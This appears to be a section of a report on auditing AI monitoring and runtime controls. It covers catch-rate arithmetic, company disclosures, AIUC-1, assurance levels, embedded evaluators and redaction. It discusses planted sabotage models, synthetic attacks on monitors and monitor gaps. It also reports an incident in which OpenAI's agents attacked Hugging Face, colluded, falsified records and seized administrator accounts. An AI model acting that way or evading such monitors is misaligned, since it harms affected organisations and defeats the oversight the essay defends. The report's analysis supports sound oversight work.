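Human review can be worth the effort when software has narrowed down the material and the reviewer has time. Anthropic tested its own audit method by planting three models it had set up to commit sabotage. The automated auditing agent identified only one on its own. A human auditor found the other two by reading some of the transcripts the automated system had scored as most concerning. Three models are too few to estimate a catch rate, and the auditor was looking for sabotage, unlike a tired reviewer with 240 emails to clear.

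### The catch rate of the whole pipeline

Suppose the retailer puts its scorer on more routes and, to reduce its reviewers' workload, adds a filter to automatically release flagged emails that look like false alarms. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the pipeline might miss some at every stage. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | Share that continues | Harmful requests left |
|---|---|---|
| The request passes through the scorer | 90% | 900 |
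| The scorer flags it | 95% | 855 |
| The later filter keeps the flag | 80% | 684 |
| A reviewer escalates it as harmful | 90% | 616 |

The whole pipeline catches about 62% of harmful requests (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90), although its scorer flags 95% of those it sees. Money is better spent on the filter than on the scorer. A perfect scorer would raise the total only to 65%, but a filter that kept 95% of the correct flags would raise it to 73%.

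The rates can be multiplied only if each is conditional on the step before. The reviewers' 90% must be measured on harmful emails that the scorer flagged and the filter kept. If the retailer instead tested its reviewers on crude examples from a training course, the 90% would apply to different emails, and the product would be of little use. Likewise, coverage must be the share of harmful requests that reach the scorer, not the share of all requests.

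A simpler check is to plant test cases at the first stage and count how many the reviewers eventually escalate. If the true escalation rate is 62%, they would escalate about 185 of 300 planted cases, and the auditor could estimate the rate as between roughly 56% and 67%. The auditor would still need to test each stage separately to find out where the other cases were dropped.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

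Few companies publish enough to fill in such a table. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, written during a 2026 fellowship at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined how companies monitor the agents that do their internal work. In offline monitoring, a separate model reads transcripts of what the agents have already done and flags suspicious ones for human reviewers, who decide what to do about them. The study found published information about offline monitoring from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

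Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard flagged transcripts before they get there. This is like publishing the 95% in the retailer's table without the 80% or the 90%.

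OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehaved 1,000 times and employees noticed only the 20 most obvious cases. A monitor that caught only those 20 would get the same perfect result as one that caught all 1,000.

GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of either company's offline monitoring from this information. It recommends that companies do five things.

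1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those attacks that the reviewers then escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they are meant to represent.

The first three figures are almost enough for an outsider to calculate a catch rate for the whole pipeline. The second combines the scorer's flags with the filter's losses, so a company could not use a good monitor's results to hide a poor filter. The first is less useful because it counts all outputs rather than only the dangerous ones. This difference can matter a great deal, as with OpenAI's figure of less than 0.1% unmonitored, though reporting by type of deployment would help.

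The fourth recommendation matters because a 62% catch rate means something different if reviewers see the case after ten minutes rather than ten days.

The companies themselves may not have all these figures. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the stages of its pipeline in which software summarises transcripts and people review them. It also says it occasionally updates filters without measuring the effect on the catch rate. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in the monitoring that OpenAI was using at the time of the test.

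### AIUC-1 and quarterly retesting

AIUC-1 is the closest thing to a ready-made audit for companies that deploy agents, such as the retailer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) reproduced the July 2026 release of this standard in its response to the consultation. The standard's requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Under each requirement, it lists what a company should do and what it may do.

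*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process from an accredited auditor's point of view. After the company chooses which agents to include, AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and helps fill them. AIUC then attacks the live system to test for risks such as data leaks and unsafe tool calls. Finally, an outside auditor compares the evidence with the standard, and AIUC issues the certificate. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC helps fix the controls that it also tests, which raises questions about independence as well as method.

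The standard's most useful feature is that it requires repeated testing. At least every three months, outside experts must test for harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's purpose, made-up information, unauthorised tool calls and any further risks the company has identified. The controls also call for quarterly attacks on the system's defences. In AIUC's example, an agent is authorised to pay refunds, and the tester tries to make it pay one it should not. The retailer could ask for the same test with an unfamiliar email address instead of the refund.

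However, none of the requirements sets a minimum catch rate or a number of test cases. Two certified companies could have run very different tests, so a customer would have to ask how many attacks the agent faced and how many succeeded. The optional list also includes several things an auditor of runtime controls would want, such as logs that expose tampering, records of human approvals and a procedure for reviewing flagged outputs. The retailer could probably get its certificate without an approval field in its log.

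AIUC-1 provides better evidence of whether controls are effective than of whether they operate day to day, while a SOC 2 Type 2 report provides better evidence of daily operation. Desai reports that the AICPA and AIUC now offer the two together. Combining them makes sense if both cover the same system. If the SOC 2 report covered the retailer's customer database and the AIUC-1 certificate covered its agent, neither might cover the review queue.

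### When a finding expires

If the retailer changes its scorer the day after a quarterly test, customers may rely on the old result for nearly three months. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when any condition no longer holds. They also propose occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, along with reviews after major changes and continuous automatic checks of the rest.

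At the retailer, a change would not have to invalidate the whole audit.

| Change | Findings that lapse | What the auditor can keep |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model | Results of planted cases, because the new model may write different emails and refuse different requests | The list of routes, if the tools are the same |
| New scorer | Catch rate, false alarm rate and the reasons for the threshold | Tests of whether the pipeline enforces a hold |
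| New threshold | Both rates and the test of the reviewers' workload | The planted cases' scores, from which to recompute the scorer's catch rate |
| New use, such as paying refunds | Claims, routes and tests that involve refunds | Findings about email, if the two share no components that changed |

AIUC's longer list of changes that should prompt reassessment includes new data sources, permissions, customers and threats. A new threat can make a finding out of date even if the retailer has changed nothing, for instance when fraudsters invent a trick that resembles none of the planted cases. A finding therefore needs an end date as well as a list of conditions.

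Small changes are the hardest to judge. AIUC-1 gives a 10% change in test performance, in either direction, as an example of a change that needs formal approval. For a scorer with a 90% catch rate, a 10% fall would lower the rate to 81% and nearly double the number of missed emails. A company that used this limit could let through one 9% change after another without approval. The retailer would do better to set its limit in missed cases and to measure from the last audited version instead of the previous one.

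A company can also state in advance which changes will leave a finding valid. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined one such assessment, in which Anthropic argued that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage and that this conclusion would also apply to future models within a specified scope. The company can then avoid a new audit for every minor update, provided someone checks that each new model falls within the scope. For the retailer, software could do part of this check by comparing the versions in each decision record with those in the audit report. When they differ, the retailer should stop showing the certificate until the auditor has rerun the relevant tests.

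### Whether audits become box-ticking

Critics of audits argue that companies learn to satisfy the auditor instead of reducing harm. An auditor can confirm in minutes that a policy exists, while testing the policy takes weeks and may annoy the client. Brundage and colleagues want many more AI audits, but they list the danger of a "checkbox exercise" among the main challenges.

Older audit regimes give the critics good evidence. An order from the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to have an outside assessor review its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were operating effectively enough in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users through an app. In 2019 the Commission responded by making the audits more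 demanding. Its new order required the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and not to rely mainly on what Facebook's managers said.

The EU's Digital Services Act is more demanding. The largest online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, publish the report and, if the verdict is not fully positive, explain within a month what they will do about it. Among other duties, auditors check whether a platform has taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks. To judge whether a measure is effective, an auditor has to do more than confirm that it exists. But the Act does not say how much harm a measure has to prevent, so a platform and its auditor are largely free to choose an easy standard. The Act is therefore better evidence that a law can require auditors to assess effects than that auditors know how to measure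 them.

Planted cases make superficial compliance harder, but a company can learn to pass those too. If every retailer faces the same quarterly test, suppliers will tune their scorers to it. AIUC warns that relying on a few testing methods can give many companies the same false confidence. The auditor should write new cases each time, keep them secret until the test is over, and publish the number missed as well as the verdict. The auditor should also replace the fictitious customers, since teaching a scorer to recognise 300 fake accounts is much easier than teaching it to recognise fraud.

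## Who may audit, what they may see and what they may publish

An auditor can use secret test cases and publish the results only if the audited company agrees to both. The seventh premise is that the auditor can see enough of the system and report what it finds. Suppose the retailer hires a firm that had no part in building its pipeline, but the retailer chooses which log entries the firm receives and deletes the number of missed test cases from the final report. The retailer then still decides what its customers learn, even though an outside firm did the audit.

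### The parts of independence

An auditor can be independent of a company in one respect but not in another, so it helps to ask about each separately.

| Question | How the retailer could influence the result | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | It renews the contract only after a good report | A fee that does not depend on the result, and a cap on how much of the auditor's income comes from one client |
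| Who chooses the auditor? | It approaches three firms and hires the most lenient | Standard contract terms, or selection by someone else, such as an insurer |
| Who sets the scope? | It leaves out the tool that exports files | The auditor may widen the scope during the audit |
| Who controls the evidence? | It supplies 500 log entries of its own choosing | The auditor draws the sample and counts an unexplained refusal against the retailer |
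| Who can redact? | It calls the number of missed test cases confidential | Fixed categories, with an outsider to settle disputes |

Most of these safeguards follow proposals by Brundage and colleagues. They note that other professions often treat an auditor's independence as threatened once one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Few companies build the most capable models, so an AI auditor may struggle to stay below that limit. Even with a fixed fee, the auditor may fear that it will lose next year's work if it writes a bad report. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour moving away from payment by the audited company, and call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

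Individual auditors can have conflicts of interest too. Many experts on the most capable models own shares in the companies that build them, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other experts contribute if they disclose their holdings. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

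An auditor can depend on a company as much for access as for money. Even an auditor that accepts no fee cannot do its work if the company stops letting it in.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's conclusions can be only as strong as its evidence, however independent it is. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit supports. The costs are their own rough estimates.

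| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or more; $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard tests of one system revealed no glaring problem | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company followed its stated practices in the areas examined | The other areas are similar, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
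| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | The findings very probably hold for the whole company | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | The findings hold even if the company tried hard to cheat | The hardware's supply chain and the cryptographic tools are sound |

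At AAL-1, the auditor queries the system with its safety filters on and off, and reads the documents the company provides. This could reveal that the system writes working attack code, but not that staff ignore the documents. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads records of its decisions and interviews staff in several departments. These checks could reveal that the company reported only its best results, but not that it was hiding a whole system.

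An AAL-3 auditor may examine anything, including the models' weights, and receives automatic reports of changes. At AAL-4, several teams work separately, inspect buildings without notice and check the hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues have in mind something like the verification of an arms control treaty, for example between the United States and China.

A January 2026 paper recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders among them. It judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Both of these higher levels require reliable compute accounting, which means tracking a company's processor use closely enough to reveal undeclared training runs, and this is technically hard. AAL-4 also needs hardware that can prove what it is running and logging tools that are mathematically proven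 correct. The paper suggests that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but calls both dates uncertain.

The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which all assess AI systems or companies and would gain work if developers adopted the scheme. That is a reason to be careful with the recommendations, but the table's last column is useful to readers of any audit, whoever did it.

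### Access to a runtime pipeline

Adapted from developers to the retailer's pipeline, the levels might look like this.

| Access | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A copy from the retailer | Direct reading of the live settings | A report of every change | Proof from the hardware that these settings are running |
| Scorer queries | Test emails, with the scorer on and off | Exact scores, and saved versions of the scorer | The scorer's weights and training data | The same, with proof of which version ran |
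| Raw logs | Excerpts | A random sample drawn by the auditor | All logs, including the mail server's | All logs, checked against hashes held outside |
| Staff interviews | A few managers | Engineers, managers and reviewers | Anyone relevant | Anyone relevant, at short notice |
| Live testing | A test copy of the system | Planted cases in the live system | Planted cases all year | Unannounced tests, including attacks on the log |

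The retailer's claims require different levels of access to verify. To confirm that the pipeline held emails scoring 0.80 or more, an auditor needs at least the AAL-2 sample, because the retailer could take its excerpts from a quiet week in March. Checking that no email bypassed the scorer requires AAL-3 access, because the auditor has to compare the whole log with the mail server's records.

The top levels are easier for the retailer to reach than for a developer. The retailer has no training runs to keep secret, its pipeline is small, and it can send hashes to an outsider for a few dollars a day. It could therefore offer AAL-4 evidence about its log while the rest of its audit stayed at AAL-2. The auditor should state the level for each finding, because a single level for the whole audit would either understate the strong evidence or overstate the weak evidence.

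However, the retailer can't grant access it doesn't have. If another company hosts the scorer, the auditor may be able to send it test emails but not see its weights or change history. The retailer would have to write the auditor's rights into its contract with that company, preferably before signing it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

AI developers host the most advanced arrangements for outside scrutiny. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that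 would work inside the company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| Redaction | Sensitive information in set categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |

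The terms of an auditor's access matter more than whether the auditor is called "embedded". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it may redact certain categories of information and decides which passages fall into them. A company with that power can interpret the categories too broadly, and readers cannot check its decisions because they never see the redacted passages.

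METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redaction can limit the evidence in a published assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

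A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report. White wrote in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the missing information could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

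The published conclusions are still useful because METR saw the evidence and has a reputation to lose, and its table shows where the argument has gaps. But readers who could not check Anthropic's claims now have to trust METR's. Customers would be in the same position if the retailer's auditor reported that the catch rate was adequate but the retailer had blacked out the rate.

OpenAI's terms are narrower, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes them in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

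However, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so it can notice if a redaction hid bad news rather than a trade secret. But it is part of the organisation under review and would have to be willing to act.

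Apollo Research has similar rights. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls them "meta-transparency", meaning freedom to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI may redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report that.

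Suppose a reviewer at the retailer tells the auditor that the team releases everything in the last hour of a shift. Under OpenAI's rule, the auditor could publish this only if the retailer confirmed it or other evidence showed it. A good log would supply that evidence, because it records when each reviewer opened and released each email. Without a log, the retailer could suppress this important statement by refusing to confirm it.

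METR's work at OpenAI shows how a company can share control over the scope of an assessment. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample versions of the model from that run and see transcripts and OpenAI's monitoring records. There is only preliminary agreement on a further assessment of the monitors themselves.

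Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the insides of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not count it as an independent audit.

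OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it expects to negotiate a broader assessment for early 2027.

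Short pilots also differ from what Charnock and colleagues recommend, which is continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. Auditors on a six-week visit can establish what OpenAI's tests covered during that time, but the company can change the tests after they leave.

### Was the Hugging Face investigation independent?

The sharpest dispute about these terms concerns the investigation of OpenAI's agents after their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI limited the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues to activity between 7 and 13 July, although the agents were also active before and after. The visit was planned for two days, but when the data turned out to have gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days on site. They could not query the model behind most of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers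 could not either. OpenAI could also redact the report.

Critics said no other industry would call this investigation independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates and a short list of questions, which did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of misbehaviour. The team was too small to read the records without help from OpenAI's models. Most importantly, the investigators needed OpenAI's goodwill to be included in the next investigation, so OpenAI could influence them without making threats. Some critics wanted a law giving investigators access and editorial freedom similar to what the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

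Others replied that OpenAI did not have to give outsiders any access, and that the alternative to an outside investigation was OpenAI's own account. OpenAI did supply more data when the investigators asked for it. The published report was also unflattering, describing agents that colluded, falsified records and took over administrator accounts. Some of the critics praised the investigators for stating the restrictions openly and directed their complaints at OpenAI.

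Both sides are partly right about whether the investigation was independent. The investigators' analysis seems to have been their own. They published gaps they found in OpenAI's first set of transcripts, which investigators beholden to OpenAI would have been unlikely to do. But OpenAI controlled the scope and could redact the report. The report is therefore good evidence about what happened in the week it covers and very weak evidence about other weeks. Calling it "an independent analysis of a week that OpenAI chose" would have avoided much of the argument.

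The retailer could create the same problem without meaning to. If it asked an auditor to investigate the leaked order history but supplied only the records from the day of the leak, the auditor might fully explain that leak and miss 20 others.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord on AI with several large companies. As Desai summarises it, developers are to watch for risks, set up their own controls and have outsiders check that those controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the company's response.

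The accord set no dates. In early December, its six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
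| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum in-house standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| If possible, a meeting at which independent board members check compliance | January 2027 |

The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls. Those standards are internal, so each company may write the standards that its auditor applies. An auditor who agreed to that could confirm that a company had met its own standards even if they were low.

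Desai objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before an assessment begins and independent review of the assessors' work.

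Desai has a commercial interest in such rules, which would probably bring business to her accredited firm, Schellman, and keep out some competitors. Her description of the gap still seems correct. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord, even though the terms of those assessments range from Transluce's unpaid review to Goodfire's work for internal researchers.

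### Binding duties

Some laws require outside checks, but only in some cases. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits only of the largest online platforms. The EU's AI Act requires an approved outside body to assess certain high-risk products and some biometric systems before they go on sale. For most of the Act's other high-risk uses, providers may do the assessment themselves. The EU has postponed these assessment duties, among others.

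California's SB 53 (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use outside assessors. The law as passed does not require them to be audited.

None of these laws would make the retailer hire an auditor for its customer-service agent. But if the retailer handles Europeans' personal data, a data protection authority can demand information and carry out its own data protection audit under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The retailer cannot choose the authority, limit the scope or edit the decision. However, the authority is more likely to audit the retailer after a leak than before one, and it would check whether the retailer obeyed data protection law, not whether the scorer catches 90% of harmful emails.

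### Embedded researchers, audit firms and government inspectors

Three kinds of auditor are competing for this work, and embedded researchers know the most about the systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models from outside could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. The same is true of a runtime pipeline, where someone who works beside the engineers may hear about a forgotten file-sharing account that no diagram shows.

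The same closeness is the main objection. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

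Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Their daily work is similar, but bank examiners have more power because they act under a law and the bank cannot end the arrangement. Anthropic seems to accept that governments have a role. EconoTimes reports that the company plans to propose, by 15 December, how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

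Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims and publish the results. A company could still refuse them entry, but a public list of claims would at least show which ones nobody had checked.

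Accredited audit firms have rules that embedded researchers often lack, including standards for conflicts of interest and peer review. They can also compare many clients. But a firm bound by such rules can still give a poor opinion, as PwC's assessment of Facebook showed, and few accountants can tell whether a safety scorer has a blind spot. Desai says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. Many firms also sell consulting, which Brundage and colleagues want strictly separated from audits, so Anthropic's customers might reasonably ask what other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

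Government inspectors have the strongest claim to independence if the law gives them power. Without it, they depend on permission like everyone else. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Three months later, Anthropic praised its work with the UK's AI Security Institute in a letter to Parliament. The two accounts are compatible because a voluntary partner can cooperate on one model and decline on the next.

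Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, staff and speed to audit the most capable models. They think government involvement is probably necessary at AAL-4, where auditors may need access to national security information and the power to enforce their findings. They also suggest a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron accounting scandal.

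A combination is better than any of the three. The law can give auditors the right of entry, technical specialists can do the testing, and an accreditation body can check the specialists. The retailer needs only a modest version of this. An audit firm could lead the work and sign the report, while a specialist team plants the test cases. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit, so that neither could blame the other if the review queue went untested.

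Audits would also need shared methods to be comparable. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, as saying that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. If ten retailers' auditors each invented their own test, customers could not tell whether a 92% catch rate was better than an 88% one. Auditors could agree on which kinds of attack to plant, and how many of each, without sharing the test cases.

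### Protecting secrets

Companies have good reasons to worry about deep access. An outsider who can read a developer's code and weights could steal them, or a hacker could steal them from the outsider. The retailer's auditor could learn which fraudulent emails the scorer misses and see customers' home addresses. The risk grows when one auditor works with competing developers, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI.

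Other industries routinely handle similar secrets. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a buyer's "clean team" studies confidential data but stays out of business decisions that could exploit it. They also list other safeguards: auditors working on the audited company's premises, monitored computers owned by that company, separate auditors for separate parts of the system, and legal liability for leaks. Transluce's staff will work on site with devices supplied by OpenAI.

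Auditors also need their own controls. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy that sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted even within METR. A leak would then expose only what a few people knew. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding evaluators can be safer than ordinary outside testing, because it gives them more access under stronger security controls.

A secure test environment can protect the company's secrets while preventing the company from seeing the auditor's test cases and training its scorer on them. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this on protected processors using OpenMined's software, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use. The retailer could do something simpler today by giving the auditor a locked room, a copy of the scorer and a computer with no internet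 connection.

These measures answer the objection to access better than the objection to publication. A locked room keeps a trade secret from leaking during the audit, but that secret may still be the best evidence for the auditor's published conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publish a shorter version. It would be sensible to send disputes over redactions to an arbitrator whom neither side can dismiss, who could read the passage and decide whether it reveals a secret or merely embarrasses the company.

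Much of the important information about a runtime control does not need to be secret. The retailer can publish the control's coverage, the number of planted cases, the number missed and the date of the test without telling a fraudster which words to use. A rule that lets the retailer redact wording but never these details would protect the scorer and still let customers see the results.

Auditors should delay publishing some findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly give companies such a period, and it is reasonable if the auditor sets the end date. Suppose the retailer's auditor finds that any email with an attachment bypasses the scorer. Publishing this immediately would help thieves, but if the auditor had to wait for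 the repair, the retailer could keep the finding secret by leaving the fault in place. The contract should give the retailer a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, after which the auditor publishes whether or not the retailer has fixed the fault.
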